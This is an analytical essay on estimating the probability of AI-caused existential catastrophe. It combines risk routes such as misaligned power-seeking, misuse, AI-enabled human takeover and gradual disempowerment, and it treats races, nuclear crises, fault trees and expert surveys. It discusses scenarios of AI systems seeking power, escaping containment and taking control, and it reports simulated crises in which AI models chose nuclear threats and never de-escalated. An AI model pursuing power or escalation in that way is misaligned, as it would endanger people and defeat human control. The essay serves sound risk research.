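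These percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out regulators, employees who refuse to cut corners, and second chances after a small accident. It assumes that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assigns every firm the same payoff in a disaster. A company that expected to escape the worst of it would presumably take even more risk. The model is better evidence of whether a new rival raises or lowers the risk than of how much the risk changes.

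A later paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), describes a game in which people competed to develop a technology and could choose a faster, unsafe method. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe method more often. This fits the version of the model in which teams know only their own capability, where the weakest teams take the fewest precautions. But players in a game have much less to lose than a company that might cause a disaster.

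Economists disagree about secrecy. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and share the risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to sustain a slower pace, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance of capabilities was safest. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose once and can't hold each other to anything, while firms that want to keep to a slower pace over several years need to see what their rival is doing. Leaks about rivals' progress could therefore raise the risk estimate of someone who expects no cooperation and lower that of someone who expects a treaty.

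The effect of an AI race belongs in the inputs to the misalignment estimate. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that deployed systems would seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage, assuming his earlier premises held. If someone thought intense competition raised that to 80%, his overall estimate would rise from 5.1% to 6.3%. But Carlsmith expected somebody careless to deploy a dangerous system, so his 65% already includes part of the effect of competition. Before raising that figure, an estimator should decide how much competition Carlsmith had assumed.

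### AI and nuclear crises

Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to retaliate after an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes a formula for when a first strike would pay. Suppose the attacker would gain $V$ by disarming its rival, has a probability $\pi$ of destroying every weapon the rival could fire back, would suffer damage $D$ from retaliation, and must pay $I$ to attack at all. It breaks even when

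$$\pi V - (1 - \pi)D - I = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad V = \frac{I + (1 - \pi)D}{\pi}$$

With invented values of 100 for $D$ and 1 for $I$, a strike with a 10% chance of success would benefit the attacker only if the prize were worth at least 910. At a 50% chance, the prize would only have to be worth 102. Technology that helps an attacker find its rival's weapons can therefore greatly weaken deterrence without changing how destructive the weapons are.

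AI might weaken nuclear deterrence in several ways. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-based intelligence work could make it much easier to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could quickly knock out command systems. Shanahan writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI systems able to reliably find submerged missile submarines could make a state less confident that it could retaliate. A state that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early in a crisis, even if it would much rather have peace.

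The formula also suggests why an AI race might be harder to restrain than a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a state that waits will probably survive, so the prospect of terrible damage discourages an attack. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, a state that waits is no safer, because its rival might cause the catastrophe anyway. This conclusion relies on the strong assumption that whoever builds AGI first will completely dominate everyone else.

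AI could also affect a crisis by changing how leaders make decisions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) notes that military AI can influence nuclear escalation even if no nuclear system uses it. It may leave leaders less time to decide, and an opaque recommendation from a decision-support system can bias them towards acting.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, offers some experimental evidence about the advice such systems might give. Payne had AI models play opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. According to Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises*, the models engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. None of the three models chose to surrender or de-escalate. GPT-5.2, one of the three, was fairly restrained in open-ended games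 but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, which is worrying if AI also shortens real crises. But no one's life depended on these games, and each model played against another model instead of a frightened president with advisers. The results are a reason to distrust such systems as advisers, but they aren't enough to estimate the probability of war.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that using nuclear weapons will always be a political decision. In late 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch them. This is a good reply to scenarios in which a machine launches the missiles by itself, but a weaker reply to SIPRI, because a president who keeps sole control over launches can still have less time and worse advice. AI might also make a crisis safer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) lists greater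 confidence in warnings of an attack among the possible benefits.

The estimate also depends on how dangerous the world would be without AI, because a given percentage increase from AI adds more risk if the starting probability is higher. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), the New START treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor.

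Suppose, for illustration, that without AI the chance of a major nuclear war is 0.5% a year, that AI raises it by half, and that one in fifty such wars becomes an existential catastrophe. Over the 45 years from 2026 to 2070, AI adds about 0.11 expected wars and 0.2 percentage points of existential risk. If AI instead cut the chance of war by a fifth, it would reduce existential risk by about 0.1 percentage points. An estimate of the total risk from AI should count the wars that would not have happened without AI but not subtract wars that AI prevented, because the total is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Someone deciding whether to restrict military AI needs the net figure, which does subtract them.

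### How routes interact

Competition and nuclear crises are examples of one development changing the probability of another. Routes interact in four ways, and each leads to a different mistake in estimates that treat the routes separately.

#### One route makes another likelier

*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes how competition amplifies other risks, as when one company cuts its safety tests short and its rivals feel pressure to do the same. In Chin's longer example, an AI race causes geopolitical tension, and an authoritarian regime then uses AI to launch a cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons.

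Suppose there is a 30% chance of an intense race, and that misaligned AI has a 10% chance of taking over if the race happens and a 4% chance if it doesn't. The overall risk is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 4%, or 5.8%. An estimator who considered only the case without a race would publish 4%, while one who had already averaged over both cases should not add anything further for the race.

#### Two developments open a route together

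According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, hackers might try to start a nuclear war between their enemies by interfering with automated launch systems. The hackers couldn't do this if people still controlled every step, and the automation might work safely if nobody attacked it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar category of risk among groups of AI agents, called "meta-risks", which do no harm by themselves but turn simple problems into complex failures of the whole system.

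Here is an example with invented inputs. There is a 20% chance of a great-power war that is terrible but not existential. Whether or not the war happens, there is a 30% chance that a laboratory has a misaligned AI system that its staff keep safely contained. If both are true, there is a 25% chance that people lose control permanently, perhaps because a government orders the laboratory to connect the system to its military networks. The risk from this route is

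$$0.20 \times 0.30 \times 0.25 = 0.015$$

or 1.5%. The table shows why two specialists working separately would both miss it.

| World | Probability | Result for the war specialist | Result for the misalignment specialist | Contribution to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither development | 56% | No catastrophe | No catastrophe | 0% |
| War only | 14% | No catastrophe, since people recover | No catastrophe | 0% |
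| Contained system only | 24% | No catastrophe | No catastrophe, since containment works | 0% |
| Both | 6% | No catastrophe, since people recover | No catastrophe, since containment works | 1.5% |

Each specialist's chain ends at "no catastrophe" in every row. Both specialists are right about the worlds they had in mind, and their estimates add up to zero.

The misalignment specialist could have found the missing risk by asking how often containment would fail across all worlds, including those at war. That probability is 20% × 25%, or 5%, and 5% of the 30% is the same 1.5%. A conditional chain can therefore include interactions if the person filling it in remembers them. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to cover wartime as well as peacetime, so someone adding 1.5 points to his 5.1% would first have to judge how much he had already allowed for war.

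Ord is sceptical about what he calls "double catastrophes". If two disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is about 1 in 10,000 unless something links them. He found it hard to find a combination with a high probability, though he said he was open to a more frightening example. His objection is strong for scenarios that need two rare disasters, such as a supervolcano and a pandemic. It matters less here because neither factor is rare or a catastrophe in itself. A link between them would increase the risk further. If governments at war were more likely to fund reckless projects, and this raised the chance of a misaligned system to 50% in wartime, the 1.5% would become 2.5%.

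In the same interview, Robert Wiblin also worries that people like stories in which several things go wrong, and that vivid details can make a story seem more likely even though every added detail makes it less likely. If vividness had led someone to set all three inputs at twice their true values, the true figure would be an eighth of 1.5%, or about 0.2%.

#### One event prevents another

An early accident might frighten governments into imposing controls that prevent a later catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an accident, and that the later risk is 3% if it happens and 8% if it doesn't. The overall risk is 5.5%, so an estimator who ignored the possibility of an accident and used 8% would be 2.5 points too high.

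But an accident is also evidence that AI systems are harder to control than people thought, so the estimated risk afterward might still be above 3%, even though the controls lower it. Governments also don't always respond to danger by cooperating. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as cases in which rival nations contained the effects of new technology, but Perry World House finds that nuclear-armed states are now responding to growing risks by investing in deterrence instead.

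#### A remedy for one route feeds another

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, since fewer competitors usually make the race safer. In their model, a single team would have no reason to skimp on safety. But the model counts any working AI as a success for the team that built it, even if the team then uses it to rule the world. A single team with the only powerful AI would have the exclusive access that Davidson and his co-authors consider a risk factor for coups.

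Centralising AI could have the same effect if governments did it to prevent misuse. Suppose that putting all powerful AI into one closely guarded project cut the risk from terrorists from 2% to 0.5% but raised the risk of a permanent human takeover from 1% to 3%. The sum of the two risks would rise from 3% to 3.5%, although a specialist who looked only at terrorism would see a large improvement.

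A worse mistake is possible if different people estimate the two risks. The terrorism specialist might assume that the project exists and give 0.5%, while the coup specialist assumes that it doesn't and gives 1%. The sum, 1.5%, is half the risk without the project and less than half the risk with it. Estimators should therefore agree on which remedies to assume before giving numbers.

### Finding the links and putting numbers on them

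Research published since 2025 describes how AI risks interact more than it estimates how likely those interactions are. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that extreme outcomes need not come from a defect in any one system. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition as distinct but interacting pathways. They reject a single equation covering all the pathways and deliberately give no probability of extinction. Chin warns that real risks are interconnected but analyses each one separately. Nobody seems to have published a probability of existential catastrophe from interactions between routes.

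*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a method. Engineers can assess a power station by listing its parts, finding out how often each one fails, and combining the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for AI, because modern systems don't divide neatly into parts and can fail in ways nobody listed. In their method, assessors trace causal paths from a system's abilities to harms in society, write down their assumptions, and estimate likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

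Broad bands reflect real uncertainty, but multiplying even a few of them produces a range too wide to be useful. All three inputs to the 1.5% example lie between 10% and 100%. If an assessor knew only that, the product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%.

#### Asking experts about links

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed in the 1960s, is one way to get narrower figures. Experts first estimate the probability of each event by itself, then again assuming that another event has happened. The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar when it asked how likely a deadly epidemic would be if AI matched a team of virologists.

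An expert's answers have to be consistent with each other, and the organiser can check that they are. Suppose an expert puts the chance of a great-power war at 20%, the chance of losing control of AI at 5%, and the chance of losing control if there is a war at 30%. The chance of both a war and a loss of control is then 20% × 30%, or 6%, which is more than the 5% the expert gave for losing control with or without a war. At least one of the three answers must change. The check can't show which one, but the expert may realise that the 5% was an estimate for peacetime.

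Asking about links might also inflate the answers. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave a higher probability when the question named a mechanism, and every question about a link names one. If experts slightly overestimate each of dozens of links, the sum could be far too high.

#### Too many pairs

If accidents have their own row, there are seven routes besides interactions, and they form 21 pairs. An expert would have to answer two questions about each pair, or 42 in total, because a war might make a loss of control more likely by a different amount than a loss of control makes a war more likely. The MIT repository's 24 subdomains form 276 pairs and would need 552 questions, which would take each expert 46 hours at five minutes per question. The subdomains also form 2,024 possible groups of three.

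Even a complete set of answers would miss some interactions, because interactions can involve conditions that are not themselves routes to catastrophe. The 1.5% example combines an ordinary war with a contained AI system, and neither would appear on a list of ways AI could ruin the future. An estimator would have to add conditions such as wars, depressions and election crises to the list, which would make the number of pairs grow even faster.

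An estimator can drop most pairs of developments quickly, since a route that needs both can't be more likely than the less likely of the two. If the cutoff is 0.1%, any pair that includes a 1 in 10,000 event falls below it. It makes sense to start with developments that are fairly likely and that specialists have classed as survivable, because nobody has examined their combinations.

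## Adding the routes together

An estimator who has worked through the routes one at a time ends up with a handful of probabilities that don't match. One may run to 2070 and another to 2100, and a third may assume that advanced AI already exists. Turning them into a total takes five steps:

1. Restate every estimate for the same event and the same date.
2. Mark any estimate that holds only if something else is true, for example that no other catastrophe has happened first.
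3. Work out the lowest and highest totals that the estimates allow.
4. Judge how the routes depend on each other, and narrow the range accordingly.
5. Publish a range, along with the assumptions behind it.

One example, with invented numbers, will serve for all five steps.

### Matching the event and the date

The estimator wants the probability of an existential catastrophe by the end of 2070 and has found estimates for five routes.

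| Route | Estimate as found | What the estimator assumes | By the end of 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | 5% by 2070 | Nothing further | 5% |
| Misuse | 6% by 2070 for an attack that kills a tenth of humanity | A third of such attacks become existential catastrophes | 2% |
| AI-enabled human takeover | 4.6% by 2070, if advanced AI exists | Advanced AI is 65% likely, and takeover needs it | 3% |
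| Gradual disempowerment | 6.6% by 2100 | The same risk every year from the end of 2026 | 4% |
| Multi-agent failure | 0.023% a year | The same risk every year for 44 years | 1% |

Each conversion requires another guess. For example, if gradual disempowerment can't happen before the end of 2050, the same 6.6% by 2100 becomes only 2.7% by 2070.

The easiest mistake is to copy a conditional figure without converting it to an unconditional one. Using 4.6% for human takeover would treat advanced AI as certain. If all five figures had been conditional on advanced AI, forgetting to multiply them by its 65% probability would inflate the total by about half.

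### The lowest and highest totals

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely futures, and catastrophe occurs through misaligned power-seeking in 50 of them, misuse in 20, human takeover in 30, gradual disempowerment in 40 and multi-agent failure in 10. The total risk is the share of futures in which catastrophe occurs through at least one of these routes.

If the marks pile up as much as possible, the smaller routes fall only on futures that already have a mark for power-seeking. Then 50 futures have marks and the total is 5%. If no two marks share a future, 150 have marks and the total is 15%. In general,

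$$\max(p_1, \dots, p_n) \;\le\; P(\text{at least one route}) \;\le\; p_1 + \dots + p_n$$

The right-hand side is the union bound, which mathematicians also call Boole's inequality. Neither side requires any knowledge of how the routes are related.

Ord's figures fit the rule. His total is 16.7%, which lies between his largest estimate, 10%, and the sum of his four largest estimates for human-made risks, 18.7%. His estimates are so round that the gap between 16.7% and 18.7% doesn't mean much.

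The upper limit covers only the routes on the list. If the estimator has forgotten one, the true total could exceed 15%, but the lower limit of 5% would still hold. An interaction route that nobody has counted elsewhere becomes a sixth entry.

### When one catastrophe prevents another

The right total also depends on what each figure means. The 5% might be the probability that misaligned power-seeking is the first existential catastrophe. A future can have only one first catastrophe, so if all five estimates have this meaning, no future is counted twice and the total is exactly 15%. The parts of Christiano's 46% can be added because he kept them separate, and the five contributions in the AI Safety Camp map can be added because its kinds of world don't overlap.

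Alternatively, a figure might be the probability that a route would cause a catastrophe if no other route had already caused one. Medical statisticians call this problem competing risks. A patient who dies of a heart attack can't later die of cancer, so curing heart disease would increase the number of cancer deaths even if cancer became no more dangerous.

Say one route has a 50% probability, and a second has a 20% probability on the assumption that the first has not happened. The 20% applies only to the half of futures that escape the first route, so the second adds 10 points:

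$$0.50 + (1 - 0.50) \times 0.20 = 0.60$$

The total is 60%. Adding the two figures as they stand would give 70%.

The total of Critch's two estimates depends on how the second is defined. He gives 35% for sudden loss of control and 50% for gradual replacement, which add up to 85%. If the 50% applied only to futures without an early loss of control, the total would be 35% + 0.65 × 50%, or 67.5%.

People who estimate slow routes are particularly likely to give conditional figures without saying so. Anyone imagining how institutions might drift away from human interests by 2100 is probably imagining a world in which no pandemic or rogue AI system caused a catastrophe in 2040.

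With small probabilities the distinction hardly matters. If each of the five estimates in the example assumes that the routes above it in the table have not happened, the chance of avoiding them all is

$$0.95 \times 0.98 \times 0.97 \times 0.96 \times 0.99 = 0.858$$

The total is then 14.2%, less than a point below the sum.

### How much dependence matters

The same multiplication gives the total if the routes are independent, meaning that learning whether one would happen would not change the probability of the others. AI risks are unlikely to be independent. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticises published attempts to quantify those risks for tending to overlook dependence between them.

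The most obvious link is that all five routes might need advanced AI. If advanced AI is 65% likely, and catastrophes happen only in worlds that have it, the routes' probabilities within those worlds rise to 7.7%, 3.1%, 4.6%, 6.2% and 1.5%. If the routes are independent there, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.1%. Multiplying by 65% gives a total of 13.7%, only half a percentage point below the 14.2% for full independence.

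Misuse may not belong in that calculation, because it might not need such advanced AI. Treating its 2% as independent of advanced AI, and handling the other four routes as before, gives 13.9%.

A rarer shared condition has a bigger effect. The table keeps the five routes' probabilities fixed and changes only the probability of the condition they all depend on.

| Chance of the shared condition | Chance of a power-seeking catastrophe if it holds | Total for all five routes |
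|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 14.2% |
| 65% | 7.7% | 13.7% |
| 20% | 25% | 11.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 100% | 5.0% |

To bring the total down to 8.5%, the estimator would have to think that nine worlds in ten are perfectly safe and the tenth is almost doomed. That is a strong view, though somebody might hold it, for instance because they think everything depends on whether governments stop a reckless race. Anyone who relies on it to justify a low total should say so.

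Dependence between the routes can also raise the total towards 15%. If AI systems reliably obey their operators, misaligned power-seeking becomes less likely and human takeover may become more likely. This makes the two routes less likely to occur together, so there is less overlap to subtract from their sum.

Dependence matters much more to people with high estimates. Here is the example beside one with three routes of 50%, 20% and 20%.

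| | Routes of 5%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 1% | Routes of 50%, 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible total | 5% | 50% |
| Total if independent | 14.2% | 68% |
| Highest possible total | 15% | 90% |

If two independent routes have probabilities of 5% and 2%, both occur in one future in a thousand. At 50% and 20%, both occur in one in ten. Adding low estimates therefore gives nearly the right total unless the routes are strongly linked, but adding high estimates could give a total that is wrong by 22 points.

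Touzet and colleagues review two tools for handling dependence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of events in which each event has a probability for every combination of outcomes of the events it directly depends on. A copula is a formula that sets how strongly events tend to occur together without changing their separate probabilities, much as the table of shared conditions does. Both tools make the assumption about dependence explicit, but someone still has to supply it.

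### One catastrophe under two headings

Overlapping definitions cause a different problem. Suppose that the agent released to cause havoc, which then escapes human control, accounts for 1 point of both the 5% for misaligned power-seeking and the 2% for misuse. The two routes together come to

$$5\% + 2\% - 1\% = 6\%$$

and the sum for all five falls from 15% to 14%.

The 15% is still a valid upper limit, because double counting can only make a sum too high, but it is no longer a good best guess. The independence formula doesn't fix this, because it subtracts only the 0.1 points of overlap between these two routes that would arise by chance, and the true overlap is ten times as large.

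The estimator can find double counting by asking each specialist for the two or three scenarios that make up most of their estimate. If two specialists name the same scenario, the estimator uses the boundary rule chosen when listing the routes to decide which route it counts toward.

### Reporting a range

The example has a best guess of about 14% and limits of 5% and 15%, but those limits hold only if the five inputs are exact. If each input could be too high or too low by a factor of two, the total under independence could be anywhere from 7.3% to 26.8%. That range is far wider than the half-point effect of the shared need for advanced AI, so in a case like this the estimator's time is better spent on the inputs than on a sophisticated model of dependence.

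Errors in separate inputs are often related, which makes them less likely to cancel. Someone who underestimates the pace of AI progress probably underestimates the risk from several routes at once. If the chance of advanced AI rises from 65% to 90% and the risks given advanced AI stay the same, the total rises from 13.7% to 19.0%.

The limits can sometimes settle a decision without any of this work. Touzet and colleagues describe a possible system in which developers model the risks of their AI and regulators compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. If a government's tolerance for existential risk by 2070 were 1%, the largest single route would exceed it, however the routes depend on each other. A tolerance of 20% would be harder to use, because the upper limit of 15% is safely below it only if the list of routes is complete and the inputs are about right.

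A published version might read: "Together, the five listed routes give about a 14% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by the end of 2070, or 7–27% if each input could be wrong by a factor of two. Unlisted routes would add to this."

### Models that combine several causes

#### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

A fault tree joins causes with two kinds of gate. Any one event below an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while the events below an AND gate must all happen. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a global catastrophe.

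Six conditions are joined by an AND gate, so all of them must hold. Such a superintelligence must be possible, somebody must create the system that begins the process, and containment must fail. Human attempts to give the system safe goals must fail, the system must not arrive at safe goals by itself, and it must not be deterred. These conditions form a conditional chain like Carlsmith's, but the first system could be created in several ways, which are joined by OR gates. They include a new design, a complete copy of a human brain in software, and a catch-all for anything else.

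Barrett and Baum weren't always sure which gate to use. Developers might build safety measures into the system before it starts improving itself, or take them while it improves, and nobody knows whether one set would be enough or both are necessary. They marked the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability.

Suppose measures taken beforehand have a 30% chance of failing, later measures have a 40% chance, and the failures are independent. If either set of measures is enough, safety fails only when both fail, which is 12% likely. If both are necessary, safety fails when either does, which is 58% likely. An estimator who thinks these two assumptions are equally plausible would use the average, 35%.

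OR and AND gates are easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write in one sentence that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but their next sentence restates this as requiring both failures. If the two failures are independent and each has a 50% chance, the probability that containment fails is 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

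Barrett and Baum's tree has no probabilities to add, because the values were so uncertain that they left them to future work. Filling them in would give an estimate for only one route on the list, takeover by a superintelligence. The event also differs slightly, because they assume for the purposes of the paper that losing control to a superintelligence isn't in itself a catastrophe.

The method could still produce a total if an estimator put an OR gate above all the routes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that fault trees let analysts identify minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the failure. If the escaped agent appears under both misuse and power-seeking, the same combination occurs twice, and an analyst can merge the duplicates to count it once. Advanced AI would appear in most of the combinations, so the calculation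 would include the routes' shared dependence on it.

#### The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project

The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) maps the main disagreements about catastrophe from advanced AI and how they affect one another. It starts with general beliefs about AI, then covers how people might build human-level machines, how fast those machines might improve, whether they would develop goals of their own, and what safety research could do about it. It ends with possible failures, including loss of control and takeover. Its software accepts probabilities, so a user can change an early assumption, such as how quickly AI improves, and see the effect on later ones.

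This structure handles dependence well, because one belief can affect the estimates for several outcomes. It mainly maps where people disagree, and users can put in their own numbers. The topics in its summary don't include misuse by people or gradual disempowerment, so someone making an estimate would probably have to add those separately.

One use of the software also shows that combining estimates doesn't always mean adding them. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* describes a 2021 demonstration that used Carlsmith's model as its "inside view", an estimate from the details of the case. The diagram also has "outside-view" priors, which come from general considerations, and a part that weights the two. Both views answer the same question, so the right operation is a weighted average. For example, an inside view of 5% and an outside view of 1%, weighted equally, give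 3%. Adding them to get 6% would count the same danger twice.

#### The MIT expert panel

The 272 experts in the Delphi study that researchers at MIT led came closest to putting numbers on a full list of AI risks. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind it, explains that experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for each risk, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was between 2025 and 2030. These were the average probabilities of catastrophic harm under business as usual for the five risks that the panel rated most severe:

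| Risk | Probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

The probabilities add up to 89.9%, and treating the risks as independent gives a 63% chance of at least one. The panel's better-known result is that 18 risks each have a probability of 10% or more. By treating those as independent, somebody could claim at least an 85% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Their sum is at least 180%, which is useless as an upper limit.

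A footnote in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rules out combining its estimates into a probability that at least one catastrophe will happen. The researchers didn't ask for that probability, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, leads with the 18 risks but doesn't repeat the warning.

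The categories also overlap by design. According to another footnote, an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so much of its 16.6% presumably consists of harms that also appear under other headings.

The figures also come from different groups of people. Experts rated only the subjects they claimed to know, so the number rating each risk ranged from 34 to 163. About 120 people claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities and 68 in competitive dynamics. The researchers acknowledge that specialists may worry more than others about their own subject. If so, a sum would add 24 estimates, each from the group most worried about that risk, and could produce a total that no single expert would accept.

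The panel's definition of catastrophe is also wrong for this purpose. It included a million deaths, which is far short of an existential catastrophe, and global "authoritarian lock-in", which could be an existential catastrophe without a single death. The researchers point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Part of the large gap between those probabilities and the panel's must come from the threshold, but tournament forecasters also tend to give lower probabilities than specialists do.

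The panel's results are therefore useful for comparing risks, as the researchers intended, and for seeing which ones experts think ordinary precautions would reduce. For example, the experts' estimate for catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics fell by 10 percentage points to 7% when they assumed pragmatic mitigations.

A future panel could produce route estimates that can be added together if every expert rated every route, the definitions didn't overlap, and the organisers published averages. Medians may not add up to the experts' totals. If three experts each give 10% to a different route and 0% to the other two, the median for every route is 0%, so the medians add up to 0%, although each expert puts the total at 10%. The averages are about 3.3% per route and add up to 10%. The simplest safeguard is to ask each expert for a total as well.

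## Bounding the routes nobody has estimated

The worked example in the last section came to about 14% for five listed routes, and unlisted routes would add more. Someone who has only Carlsmith's 5% has even more routes left to account for. An estimator can put a number on the missing routes in four ways.

| Method | What the estimator needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling by share | An estimate for one route, and the share of all AI catastrophes that would happen that way | 5% and a share of 50% give a total of 10% |
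| Subtraction | One person's estimates for the route and for the total | A total of 35–40% and a route at 30% leave 5–10 points |
| A catch-all | A judgement of how likely all the unlisted routes are together | Ord's 1 in 30 for human-made risks nobody has foreseen |
| Listing escapes | The chance that each way of surviving works | Four escapes that each work half the time leave a risk of 6.25% |

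### Scaling by share

If misaligned power-seeking has a 5% probability and would account for half of all AI catastrophes, the total must be 10%. In general, if $p$ is the probability of one route and $s$ is its share of the total,

$$\text{total} = \frac{p}{s}$$

Carlsmith's 5% implies a total of 6.25% if the share is 80%, and 20% if the share is 25%. Guessing the share too low distorts the total more than guessing it too high by the same amount. Starting from 50%, adding 25 points to the share lowers the total by 3.3 points, while subtracting 25 points raises it by 10.

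One source for the share is a survey of people who work on AI safety and governance. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, report that they wrote to 135 researchers in August 2020 and got 75 replies. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to give the probability of each of these scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens |
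|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking | Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence |
| War | AI makes a war between humans into an existential catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened |
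| Misuse | Somebody deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war |

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each named scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". The median respondent gave a combined 50% to superintelligence, influence-seeking and easy-to-measure goals, the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control of the future. Dividing Carlsmith's 5% by that 50% gives a total of 10% across all scenarios.

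Respondents disagreed widely. A quarter gave the superintelligence scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Every scenario had at least one respondent who thought it at least 70% likely. The median respondent rated their own confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as with fair dice).

The three takeover scenarios also don't match Carlsmith's route exactly. The scenario about easy-to-measure goals doesn't need any system to seek power, so many of its cases would fail his fourth premise. If it accounts for 10 to 15 of the 50 points, the share that fits his premises is 35–40%, and the total becomes 12.5–14.3%.

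Clarke and his colleagues also defined an AI catastrophe very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by handling AI differently. Read literally, that covers a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI system would have prevented if anyone had built one. They meant to include such cases but admitted that respondents might not have realised it. Leaving these cases out would raise the share for takeover and lower the total.

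#### When the share and the estimate come from different people

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the survey's respondents also estimated the total probability of an AI-related catastrophe. Their median was about 10%, including about 5% within fifty years, which is roughly Carlsmith's horizon. If half of that 5% was for takeover, the group put takeover and everything else at about 2.5% each.

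Carlsmith's 5% for power-seeking is twice the group's figure for takeover. Dividing it by the group's share assumes he is also twice as worried as they were about war, misuse and the rest. If he instead agreed with them about those dangers, the total would be his 5% plus 2.5 points, or 7.5% rather than 10%.

The choice matters more for his later estimate. When he raised his figure to over 10%, scaling would have raised the total to over 20%, doubling the estimates for the other routes as well. But his reasons for the change were about facing highly capable machines, and they don't obviously justify doubling the estimated risk from terrorists.

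Forecasts suggest that adding can work better. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considered the risk of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, under both slow and rapid AI progress.

| By 2100 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of such a catastrophe from AI | 2% | 10% |
| AI's median share of the risk from all causes | About 30% | 67% |
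| Total implied by dividing | 6.7% | 15% |
| Left for causes other than AI | 4.7 points | 5 points |

The risk from AI rose fivefold from the slow scenario to the rapid one, but the risk from everything else hardly changed. Dividing the rapid scenario's 10% AI risk by AI's 30% share of total risk in the slow scenario would have given a total of 33%, more than twice the 15% that the median expert gave when asked directly.

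These calculations use medians, so they are only rough. AI routes are also more closely connected to each other than AI risk is to, say, the risk of an asteroid impact. Faster progress would probably raise the risk from both misuse and misalignment, though not necessarily by the same factor. For AI routes, the right answer is probably somewhere between adding and scaling.

#### Newer surveys

The 2020 answers predate ChatGPT, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey with human researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is much more recent, but its experts rated each risk separately and were not asked how the probability of an existential catastrophe would divide among them. The paper also notes that two experts rating the same risk may have imagined different causal pathways.

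For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models to estimate the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment and to choose its most likely main cause from four taken from Hendrycks and colleagues. The median probability was 10%. The models chose rogue AI in 88% of answers, the AI race in 10% and organisational failures in 1%, and almost never chose malicious use.

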